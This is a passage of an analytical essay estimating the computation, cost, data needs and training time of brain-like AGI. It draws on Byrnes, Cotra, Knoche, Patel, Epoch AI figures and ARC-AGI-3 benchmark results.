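He starts from Carlsmith's count and takes the lower values, assuming 10^13 to 10^14 spike arrivals per second and 1 FLOP for each. That gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and an RTX 4090 does about 8.3 × 10^13. He supports the 1 FLOP figure by citing a theory that the branches of a cortical neuron perform little more than simple AND and OR operations on their inputs. He also estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses store at most 100 billion bits that can't be compressed, about 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's memory.

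He then argues that even 10^14 is too high, because engineers wouldn't have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, about 30 neurons in a loop can produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer can replace them with one line of code for a sine wave. Byrnes thinks this reduces the total by a factor of perhaps 100, but he says he isn't justifying that number.

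Byrnes's 2023 figures are for running a finished AGI. *Foom & Doom 1* extends the claim to training, which it puts at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 1,000 times less than the 2 × 10^25 used for GPT-4. This is consistent with the 2023 figures. Running at 10^14 FLOP/s for a 30-year lifetime takes 10^23 FLOP, the extra factor of 100 lowers that to 10^21, and the training figure falls between the two. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, rather than a single gaming card.

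Byrnes's figure is tiny compared with LLM training. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 more than 10^26, at least 5,000 times as much. If the largest runs had grown 3.6-fold every year since GPT-4, a rate Epoch AI has measured, those of 2026 would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. GPT-5 fell well below that trend, so the real figure for 2026 may be lower.

### What a run would cost

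A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, his rough figure for a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Chip prices roughly confirm the $200,000 figure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of an AI chip in late 2026 at tens of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 chip that sustained 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about half an H100's peak speed, and lasted three years would do about 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The run would therefore take the full three-year output of six or seven such chips, worth about $190,000. Servers and electricity would add to the cost, so $200,000 is probably somewhat low.

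The second number is based on the assumption that a dollar will keep buying about 46% more computation each year. Between Cotra's price for 2019 and the commenter's for 2025, the amount a dollar buys grew by about 57% a year. But Epoch AI also reports that demand for chips still exceeds supply, which could keep prices up.

Applying the commenter's prices to the different estimates gives these costs for a single run:

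| Assumption | Computation (FLOP) | Cost in 2025 | Projected cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's training estimate | 2 × 10^22 | $13,000 | $2,000 |
| Lifetime anchor | 10^24 | $670,000 | $100,000 |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10^26 | $67 million | $10 million |
| Lifetime anchor with 1,000-fold inefficiency | 10^27 | $670 million | $100 million |
| Brain at 10^21 FLOP/s | 10^30 | $670 billion | $100 billion |

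These costs cover one successful run. A research group would also pay for failed runs, small experiments and salaries. At Byrnes's figure, salaries would be the largest expense, since one engineer earns more in a year than several runs would cost.

### Whether evolution's work has to be repeated

The lifetime anchor leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a newborn's brain. Another of Cotra's anchors includes evolution by estimating the computation performed by all the animals that lived while humans were evolving. Her estimate is above 10^40 FLOP, which is far beyond any budget.

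Two commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* argued about how much weight to give this. One thought evolution was so wasteful that its total computation is a poor guide to what engineers need. The other agreed about the waste but pointed out that evolution also had far more data than one lifetime provides. They ended up with similar views, giving some weight to both possibilities.

Byrnes thinks evolution contributed mainly a wiring plan and a set of learning rates, which a small team could find by trial and error. The computing power needed would then depend on how many trials require a full lifetime of training. The compute used to train GPT-4 would cover 1,000 such trials at 2 × 10^22 FLOP each, but only 20 at 10^24. Byrnes expects one or two full runs to be enough, because developers can choose most settings from small experiments, as he believes OpenAI did with GPT-3. If a team needed 100,000 trials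 at 10^24 FLOP each, they would cost about $67 billion at 2025 prices. Repeating even a small part of evolution's search could therefore make the project unaffordable for a small team, even if the final design were cheap to run.

### Whether one FLOP per spike is enough

Carlsmith lists several reasons why the brain might need more than 10^17 FLOP/s. The exact timing of spikes may matter, and the branches of a neuron may do a lot of processing themselves. A deep network trained to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a single neuron needed so much computation that simulating a whole brain this way might require 10^21 FLOP/s. At that rate, simulating a lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP.

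This measures the computing power needed to imitate a neuron, which may be far more than is needed to do the neuron's job. Byrnes compares this to emulators, programs that imitate old game consoles. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, and a perfectly faithful emulator of it needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Rougher emulators had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

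But the rough emulators often needed special patches for particular games, and their developers could see at once when a game went wrong. Neuroscientists don't know which details of a neuron matter for thinking, and a program that leaves out an important one may fail to learn. The emulator comparison therefore supports a low estimate of computing power more strongly for a mature brain-like program than for a first attempt.

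Computing speed also depends on how fast chips can move signals, not only on how fast they do arithmetic. Graphics cards reach their advertised speed when they multiply dense tables of numbers, but brain signals are sparse and go to scattered places. One commenter claimed that matching the rate at which signals cross the brain's connections would take 5,000 modern chips, but he got the number from an AI model and hadn't checked it. He also said that one chip can handle 200 billion crossings a second. AI Impacts estimates that the brain handles roughly 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 a second, so together these figures imply between 100 and 3,000 chips.

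Byrnes considered this problem in 2021 by imagining a brain divided among 400 chips, each handling a cube about 13.5 millimetres wide. Most connections are much shorter than that and would stay inside one chip. He calculated that traffic between chips would be about 1,000 times lower than the headline figure, but warned that he is no expert on such systems. Chips inside a data centre could probably handle that much traffic. But the calculation assumed 400 chips, so the case for a single gaming card depends on his later argument that an efficient program wouldn't need to imitate the connections at all.

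### The first version and the finished one

Byrnes's 75% applies to an algorithm that people have spent a few years improving. In 2021 he excluded "the very earliest thrown-together implementations" from his claim that computers need less computation than the brain. His hardware estimate is therefore compatible with Greenblatt's expectation that the first capable system will need 1,000 times more computation than a human lifetime. They disagree about whether the improvement happens before or after the system becomes impressive.

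Suppose the first version needs 1,000 times as much compute as a refined one. If a refined system needs 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the first version needs as much as GPT-4 did, which would cost about $13 million at 2025 prices. Hundreds of startups could raise that. If a refined system needs 10^24 FLOP, the first version costs about $670 million. Almost nobody could afford that except the largest AI companies, whose biggest LLM runs may already be that large.

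Byrnes doubts that the first success will come from a giant cluster, because far more people experiment on small machines. He expects a startup or university group that finds the algorithm to bring it to human level with whatever hardware it has. This is plausible if the first version needs only ten times as much computing power as the finished one. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the group would probably need a rich partner, which would then know about the discovery too.

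### How Cotra's forecast turned out

Cotra's forecast put transformative AI in the 2050s, and by 2026 few people who expected LLMs to reach it thought it would take that long. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander traces most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's estimate was 200%, a tripling. Cotra got spending and chip prices roughly right. Overall, she expected effective computation (the amount companies buy, adjusted for how well they use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over the six years from 2020, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700.

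She had based the low figure mainly on the estimate for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. Alexander says later research found that progress looks much slower on easy tasks like AlexNet's than on the hardest ones. If *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is right about where LLM gains come from, the faster rate may not carry over to a brain-like system.

Cotra's date barely changes when Alexander removes the extreme anchors and keeps only the estimate from the human brain. Companies were adding computing power so quickly that even large differences in the requirement changed the date by only a few years.

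The amount of computing power brain-like AGI needs affects who can build it more than when someone first can. If the largest training runs grow 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold higher requirement delays a leading company by less than two years. A small group with a fixed budget gains only from cheaper chips, and at the commenter's rate it would wait about six years for ten times the computing power.

The reassessment is much less informative about whether Byrnes's number is right. Cotra's method worked because deep learning kept improving predictably with computation. Yudkowsky objected that a new paradigm would overturn any such calculation, and Alexander notes that none has appeared. If one did, Cotra's curves for deep learning would not apply to it.

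### How many groups could build it

Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch once people know the method. His cost estimate supports this, since Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, apparently mostly to people with gaming PCs, and most university departments could afford ten data-centre chips. A training run that small would also fall far below the computing thresholds in current AI laws.

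At the plain lifetime anchor, a run would cost about as much as a few researchers' salaries, so thousands of universities and startups could probably pay for it. With the 1,000-fold penalty, probably only a few companies and governments could, and their rivals would notice a project that large. At 10^30 FLOP, nobody could complete the run today.

Running a finished system takes less hardware than training one quickly, so more groups could do it. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, 100 million of them would need the peak output of about ten million H100s. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the same chips could run ten million.

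Money also helps only the groups that have the algorithm. If its discoverers published it, anyone who could afford a run could start one immediately. If they kept it secret, other groups couldn't start a run until the algorithm leaked or they found it themselves, but the price of a run would keep falling in the meantime. At the commenter's projected prices, a run that cost $670,000 in the year of the discovery would cost about $100,000 five years later.

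## Whether fast human learning points to a missing algorithm

Even a cheap training run needs data, but Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to manage without the huge collections of text that LLMs depend on, and people seem to show that this is possible. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, takes in about 210 million words by the age of 18. Developers of leading open models report training them on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, roughly 70,000 to 190,000 times as much.

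Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that the gap is close to a million-fold for the best models. He thinks AI has improved mainly because companies have added more and better data, and he doubts that models have become much more sample efficient, meaning better at learning from a given amount of data. He even counts reinforcement learning as a way to make data, with hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. He points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and attributes this to competitors being able to copy data, but not training tricks, by querying a rival's model. The short lag is weak evidence for his view, since competitors could also rediscover the tricks.

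One explanation of the gap is that the cortex has a much better learning algorithm. Samuel Knoche disputed this the same month in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, arguing that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and that familiar methods could close most of the rest.

### Knowing what a key is for

How fast people learn depends on what they already expect. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, gave forty people a simple platform game without instructions. They finished in under a minute, using about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played the same game with new textures that disguised the ladders, enemies and goal, and they needed about 6,500. A reinforcement-learning program built for games with rare rewards needed about 4 million on either version. The disguise cut people's advantage over the program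 from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

The researchers then hid more and more cues in a larger game, with 120 new players for each version.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these object cues hidden, plus similarity between platforms | 20 | 40 |

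In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the last version, people moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay. The players still knew that the left arrow moves a character left and that things fall. The larger game was too hard for the learning program, so nobody knows how much of their lead over it people would keep with every cue hidden.

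The experiment can't show where these expectations come from. Evolution may have prepared people to notice separate objects, but nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. The players learned that in childhood, using the learning method that Byrnes and Knoche disagree about.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, hand-coded such expectations into a program called EMPA. It starts by assuming that a game consists of objects, that some of them are agents with goals, and that contact between two kinds of object has regular effects. After each step, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible set of rules. It then plans how to bring together kinds of object it hasn't yet seen touch. It chooses its moves by simulating the game under the most probable rules.

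The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human level on 79 of them. A standard deep reinforcement-learning program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where players push boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while the deep-learning program took 250,000 steps to solve two.

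EMPA needs so few steps because each well-chosen yes-or-no observation can halve the number of possible rulebooks. With ten kinds of object there are about 3.6 × 10^37 rulebooks, so in principle about 125 such observations would pick out the right one (log₂(3.6 × 10^37) ≈ 125).

When a reader cited this result in support of Knoche, Byrnes objected that EMPA doesn't use deep learning, so it isn't evidence about how efficiently deep learning can learn. Another reader answered that the result still suggests much of human efficiency comes from prior knowledge rather than the learning algorithm, especially since people slow down so much when their knowledge doesn't apply.

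Both have a point, but EMPA had a large advantage. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and its candidate rulebooks were in the language the researchers used to describe the games, so the right one was always among them. Its method mattered too. When the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with random moves, it failed badly on many games. EMPA is good evidence that built-in knowledge can cut the experience needed a thousandfold, but someone still has to find a method that uses the knowledge well.

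### Childhood as training

Knoche argues that teenagers can learn to drive in 20 to 30 hours because they have already had nearly two decades of training in how objects move, what other people are likely to do and how to control their own bodies. On this view, driving lessons are a small adjustment after that training, like the fine-tuning of an LLM.

Patel thinks the comparison still leaves a gap of three to four orders of magnitude, and a rough calculation supports this estimate. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles under its supervised self-driving software, or about 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour, which is 3,600 times as many. Knoche attributes the gap to the size of the car's computer. A small network needs more data to reach the same skill. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion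 weights, while the brain has over a thousand times as many synapses.

Byrnes accepted that comparing a person's driving lessons alone with Tesla's data is unfair, and said he hadn't relied on that comparison. He argues that no general-purpose algorithm today could train for the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. He thinks that if one could, somebody would have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

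Knoche agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but he gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method, with perhaps two years of varied driving experience, could drive as well as a person. Two years around the clock would be about 17,500 hours, far more than a teenager's lessons but less than the waking hours of a childhood. If he is right, the gap in driving would disappear. Nobody has built such a system, partly because it wouldn't fit in a car.

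Patel's better argument is that companies hire hundreds of experts to teach a pretrained model each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. He cites no research for this comparison beyond the hiring itself. Knoche points out that LLMs do learn some things quickly. They can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use a new programming interface after reading its documentation once. But they do this only within the context window. Making a new skill permanent still takes a lot of teaching, and people seem to need much less.

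### What the senses supply

Children also see, hear and touch. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that by the age of four a child has received about 57 times as much data through the eyes as a large LLM got from text. Knoche thinks this is too high, because it assumes each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second, and measurements suggest about 10 bits. He estimates visual input up to the age of 12 as

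10^6 fibres × 10 bits/s × 1.2 × 2 × 10^8 s = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

The factor of 1.2 allows for the second eye, which mostly sees the same things as the first. At about 4 bits per token, 40 trillion tokens contain 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so a child would still receive about 15 times as much information as an LLM gets from text.

This explanation has trouble accounting for people born blind, who are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes believes that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual, though he says he didn't check the figure. If so, a child born blind would receive less than 2.4 × 10^13 bits by Knoche's method, about a seventh of the information in the text. Knoche guesses that the other senses might double the total, in which case the same child would still receive about 15 times as much as the LLM. So whether blindness refutes the explanation depends on how much data the other senses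 provide. People who are both deaf and blind are harder for it to account for, and Byrnes asks that such comparisons include them.

Patel adds that deaf people who use sign language and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and still have full general intelligence. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, makes the more general objection that raw sensory data is extremely repetitive. Someone looking at a screen in a room receives millions of bits a second but learns little from most of them.

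Children can also choose what to learn next, and in theory choosing well could save an enormous amount of data. Gwern doubts that children's choices save that much, because they watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game mostly at random. Knoche is also sceptical that an ordered curriculum explains much of children's fast learning. He cites a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, in which curriculum methods brought little improvement.

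### A larger network

Patel guesses that the best models have about 5 trillion weights, far fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks learn more from each token, so size might explain part of the gap. The usual way to estimate how much is the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to LLM training runs in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

error = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

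Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens, *E* the error that no training removes, and the other letters are fitted constants. The computation for a run is proportional to *N* × *D*. If a company divides its computation in the best way, the second term is *β*/*α* times the third. An infinitely large network would make the second term zero, so the third could grow until it equalled the old sum. That would cut the data needed for the same error by a factor of

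(1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*)

With the published exponents, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, the saving is about 8.5-fold. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people learn in a quite different way, because size alone cannot close a gap of thousands or millions.

His conclusion extrapolates the formula a long way. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to ordinary networks trained on ordinary text, and companies chose their methods to save computation because text was plentiful. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training networks of several trillion weights for relatively few steps, with unusually large adjustments at each step, to see whether they generalise better from less data. It also questions whether prediction error is a good measure, because even the small GPT-2 of 2019 seems to be better than people at guessing the next word.

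According to Knoche, training on the same text four times also reduces the error almost as much as training on four times as much new text. If this saving multiplied with the 8.5 from size, which nobody has shown, the two would give a factor of 34 and leave a gap of roughly 2,000 to 6,000. Part of that gap reflects how much LLMs know. They learn medicine, law and dozens of languages, while a person needs far less text to become competent in one profession.

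### Practice in the imagination

Knoche expects most of the real improvement to come from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict what its actions will do and then practises on the predictions. One such program, EfficientZero V2, reaches a median score 1.29 times the human one after playing each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours. It beats people on 15 of the games but does terribly on some that require long exploration. In *Private Eye* it scores 100 points, while people score about 70,000.

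Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count as experience in comparisons between machines and people. AlphaZero trained on some 40 million games against itself, and those games would still count if most of them had been "in its head". A person who replays a memory has mostly stopped paying attention to the world, so mental practice replaces sensory experience instead of adding to it. One commenter suggested that the brain might run fast simulations unconsciously, which Byrnes finds implausible.

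If the brain practises that way, its learning takes more computation than its sensory input suggests. This part of Knoche's argument matters most for the small-team scenario. He thinks the remaining ways to learn from less data mostly use more computation for each real example, and he expects training an AGI to need at least 1,000 times the computation the best gaming card can supply. Byrnes replies that the brain's ability to learn from little data plays only a small part in his own low hardware estimate.

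### Unfamiliar games

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests for general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to compare how efficiently people and AI learn something new. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game is a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells with a few controls and no instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely on ideas such as objects, simple geometry, basic physics and agents with goals.

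The score counts only moves, so a player can think for as long as it likes. According to *Schema* (2026), the score compares the number of moves on each level with a first-time human baseline. Later levels carry more weight, and the penalty for extra moves is quadratic, so an AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

People can solve every game. The best AI systems scored below 1% in March, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives those two models 0.43% and 0.18%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6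 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's score.

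The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

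This result weakens Byrnes's objection to EMPA. Astra, a deep-learning system, described the games in its notes as objects with positions and rules, much like EMPA's rulebooks, although nobody wrote those particular rules into it. A pretrained network can evidently acquire expectations that let it learn a small new game about as fast as a person.

But Astra acquired them from an enormous amount of data, so we can't infer much from its score about how efficiently it learned them. Training could also have included similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that earlier models had learned from data for the previous versions of the test, and ARC Prize suspects that companies trained on large numbers of generated examples, perhaps by accident. The games are also short, with fixed rules and definite goals, so Astra's success is poor evidence about whether a deep network could learn an unfamiliar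 profession over several years.

### A fair comparison

Innate expectations must fit in the genome, and size alone appears to close only about one order of magnitude of the gap. These limits, together with the abilities of deaf and blind people, make it plausible that the brain and current models learn in somewhat different ways. The gap gives less support to Byrnes's claim about hardware, because the brain may learn from little data by using more synapses and more computation than any current model. Even a better algorithm could therefore need a data centre.

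A controlled experiment would give a network and a person the same experience. Researchers have done something similar with chicks, raising them in virtual reality to compare their vision with a Transformer's. In the full experiment, researchers would give deep networks a childhood's worth of words, sights and sounds, let them act in a simulated world, and then give each one 30 hours of driving lessons. They would try networks up to the size of the brain, with as much computation as they could get.

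If a network trained with today's methods passed the test, the data gap would come from how companies train their models, and Byrnes would be wrong that no current algorithm can learn this way. If every network failed, they could be missing either a learning algorithm or innate knowledge. Researchers could then build in knowledge of objects and agents, along with drives such as curiosity, and repeat the test. If the networks still failed, that would be much stronger evidence for an undiscovered algorithm than the raw token count is.

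The full experiment would be expensive, but a text-only version is feasible. Researchers could train networks of increasing size on 200 million words, then test whether they can learn a subject the text doesn't cover. People deaf and blind from birth would be the fairest human comparison, because they learn language without sight or sound. Researchers should also report the computation each network used, since a network that matched people only after 10^27 FLOP would undermine the case for a missing algorithm without making AGI any cheaper to build.

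## How long such a system would take to train

A person takes about 20 years to become a competent adult, and that learning can't be divided among twenty children and finished in a year because later skills depend on earlier ones. Children learn to count before they multiply, and to multiply before they can follow algebra. If a brain-like learner works the same way, a cheap training run could still be slow. Developers who had to repeat it a few times might need many years to get from an impressive system to superintelligence, even if little research remained.

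In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes agrees that slow training runs could lengthen the transition, but he expects training a system from random connections to the level of a human adult to take "maybe a couple weeks". Whether that is possible depends on how fast the chips work, how much of the experience has to come in order, and how much has to happen at the speed of the real world.

### How long the chips need

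On ten H100s, which together do about 10^16 FLOP/s at their peak, Byrnes's training figure gives:

2 × 10^22 FLOP ÷ 10^16 FLOP/s = 2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 23 days

Chips rarely sustain their peak speed, and at half that speed the run would take about 46 days. Finishing in two weeks would require 17 chips at peak speed or 33 at half speed, which is still a small cluster.

A gaming card running at 10^14 FLOP/s would need more than six years to train such a system. Byrnes writes that training on one consumer card might take "many months", but by his own figure, a card at that speed would do only about an eighth of the work in ten months. A possible explanation, from a commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is that the card can reach 10^15 FLOP/s, but only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers. That speed would shorten the run to about 230 days. Byrnes's "many months"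 is therefore right if the cortical algorithm suits graphics cards as well as ordinary neural networks do. Otherwise, training on one gaming PC would take years.

If training requires the full lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP, it would take more than three years on ten H100s and 12 days on 1,000. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes based his estimate on AlphaStar, which trained for 14 days. At the same pace, a run with ten times the computation would take 140 days, covering 30 years of experience at about 80 times human speed. He added that this pace is possible only if the brain-like algorithm can be spread over many chips as well as AlphaStar was.

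Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work. Ten H100s that trained a system in 23 days could therefore run about 300 copies of it at human speed afterwards, and those copies could help with the next version.

### How much has to come in order

Adding chips shortens training only while there is more work to divide among them. If a system had to go through a 20-year childhood entirely in sequence, it would need 73 days at 100 times human speed. To finish in two weeks, it would have to run at about 520 times human speed.

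Byrnes assumes a speed-up of "100+-fold" from a mixture of sources, which multiply:

speed-up = thinking speed × gain from parallel copies × human waste removed

With invented numbers, 50 × 5 × 2 gives 500, about what his two-week estimate requires. Some of the waste in human learning is easy to find. People sleep for a third of their lives, although the brain may do some of its learning then. Byrnes also notes that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and they didn't spend every minute of their 15 years learning efficiently.

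Thinking speed is harder to judge. If the program has to update its whole state every 10 milliseconds of subjective time, then at 500 times human speed it has 20 microseconds for each update, and a single exchange between machines in a data centre can take several microseconds. Byrnes argues that chips switch 10 million times faster than neurons. That is a large margin, but a 500-fold speed-up still requires programmers to be no more than 20,000 times worse than the brain at spreading the work across processors.

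The gain from copies depends on how much of the experience they can divide up. Let *s* be the share that has to come in order, and suppose that *N* copies split the rest evenly and pool everything they learn. With a thinking speed of *v* times a person's, the training time is

20 years × (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*) ÷ *v*

Computer scientists know this relation as Amdahl's law. With 100 copies it gives:

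| Share that must come in order | 10 times human speed | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 years | 73 days | 7 days |
| 50% | 1 year | 37 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 80 days | 8 days | 19 hours |

At 100 times human speed, even an unlimited number of copies can finish in two weeks only if less than a fifth of the experience is serial, meaning that one learner has to go through it in order. Nobody knows the share for a brain-like learner. In 2021 Byrnes asked whether copies could cut 30 years of serial experience to 15 years, or 5, or 2, and said he didn't know.

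### Pooling what the copies learn

He had come to that question through a thought experiment. Developers make ten copies of a model comparable to an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Can the developers then merge the copies into one model that is as good as if it had done all ten things in turn? He expected machine learning researchers to answer that they do this all the time, and biologists to call it science fiction. He was cautiously optimistic, provided that the subjects were different enough and the copies were merged and separated often.

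Machine learning researchers would be thinking of systems like AlphaZero, in which hundreds or thousands of copies of the program play at the same time with the same weights, each at a moderate pace. The copies send their games to a central learner, which works out how each game should change the weights, averages the results into one update and sends the new weights back to every copy. A single game gives a noisy estimate of how the weights should change, but averaging *N* independent games divides the random error by √*N*, so the learner can take larger steps and needs fewer of them.

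A commenter on Byrnes's post cited an image classifier that Geiping and colleagues trained in 2021 in 3,000 steps, each using all the data. The usual method took 117,000 small steps, 39 times as many. Using more data per step stops helping once the average correction calculated from the examples is accurate. The commenter expects an AGI to reach that point late, because it would be learning a great many complicated tasks at once. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* describes a "latency wall" that remains however much data each step uses. Each step takes at least as long as signals need to pass forwards through the network and errors to pass back, and larger networks need more operations in sequence.

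Instead of sending their experience to a central learner, copies could learn separately and merge their weight changes, but neither adding nor averaging the changes is always correct. If two copies both learn that a weight should rise from 0 to 1, the changes should be averaged, because adding them gives 2. If ten copies learn ten different things, each stored in a different weight, the changes should be added, because averaging would give each weight only a tenth of the change it needs. Real copies would learn some things in common and others separately. Merging often keeps each change small, so mistakes do less damage, which is probably why Byrnes wants frequent merging.

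A system that never stops learning also has to avoid forgetting, because neural networks tend to overwrite old skills as they learn new ones. A central learner can prevent this by mixing every subject into every step, but a copy that spends a month on trucks doesn't have this protection. Monty largely avoids the problem, and because it stores each object as a separate record, copies could presumably pool their knowledge by exchanging records. Separate records help little with language or planning, where a new idea often changes what older ones mean. Today's LLMs avoid forgetting because companies fix most of their knowledge before release, so their success isn't evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

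Some subjects are also hard to divide among copies. Ten copies can study ten topics, such as trucks and baking, in any order, but if each took one chapter of the same mathematics course, the copy with the last chapter would understand little of it. Byrnes gives the example that people learn multiplication before exponentiation, and both before the most abstract algebra. Order seems to matter less than this suggests, since LLMs learn arithmetic and advanced mathematics from text in mixed order, and the contest that Knoche cites found little benefit from an ordered curriculum. But LLMs also process tens of thousands of times more text than a person does, and they may need some of that extra text because they meet material before they have the concepts for it. If so, a brain-like learner taught out of order could lose the efficiency that was supposed to make it cheap to train.

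Children's brains also go through developmental windows, periods in which an area changes easily. A child born with cataracts may never see normally if surgeons remove them too late. If the areas for language and planning can start learning only after the sensory areas have settled, running more copies wouldn't let the stages overlap. Copies learning in parallel could still shorten each stage, and developers could adjust how fast each part of the program learns. Nobody knows how much these methods could speed up training before the result got worse.

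The commenter who cited the image classifier thought the biologists' objection failed because animals can't copy themselves and merge again, so evolution would never have used parallel learning even if the brain's algorithm allowed it. Byrnes agreed. This removes a reason for pessimism but doesn't show that merging would work. Another commenter noted that the brain learns quickly from one experience at a time. If each experience already teaches nearly all it can, copies would add little unless their experiences differed.

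Long before anyone has an AGI, researchers could use small programs to measure how much time parallel training saves. They could train ten copies of a program for an hour each, merge them, and compare the result with one copy trained for ten hours, first on unrelated subjects and then on a single subject where each lesson depends on the last.

### Experience at human speed

Faster chips can't speed up a conversation with a person or the fall of a dropped cup. Suppose that 5% of a 20-year childhood, or one year, has to happen at human speed and that copies can't share it. The other 19 years would take 69 days at 100 times human speed, so the whole run would last about 14 months. A two-week run contains only 336 hours, about eight working weeks, which leaves almost no time for interaction at human speed.

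In 2021 Byrnes considered the possibility that an AGI could learn only by controlling a robot for tens of thousands of hours, handling objects and chatting with people. Thirty thousand hours would take 3.4 years without a break. He thinks this is highly unlikely to be necessary. He expects programmers to use videos, books and virtual environments, which they can speed up, and to add comparatively little real-world practice at the end. As support, he points out that people who have lived in the real world quickly learn to get around in virtual reality. But the AGI would be moving the other way, from a simpler world to a richer one, which could take longer.

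Videos and books are easy to speed up, but they don't respond to the learner, so a system that learns from the results of its actions needs a simulator. Games are the easiest case because the game itself is what the program has to master. Monty's developers used a simulator for household objects, and AI companies buy practice environments, especially for coding. Other people are harder to simulate. LLMs could play teachers and customers at machine speed, but the learner would then absorb their mistakes about how people behave.

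Simulators also need computing power. Byrnes's estimate leaves this out because it is based on what the brain does, and a child's brain doesn't have to simulate the world around it. If simulating the surroundings took as much computation as the learner itself, training on ten H100s would take 46 days instead of 23.

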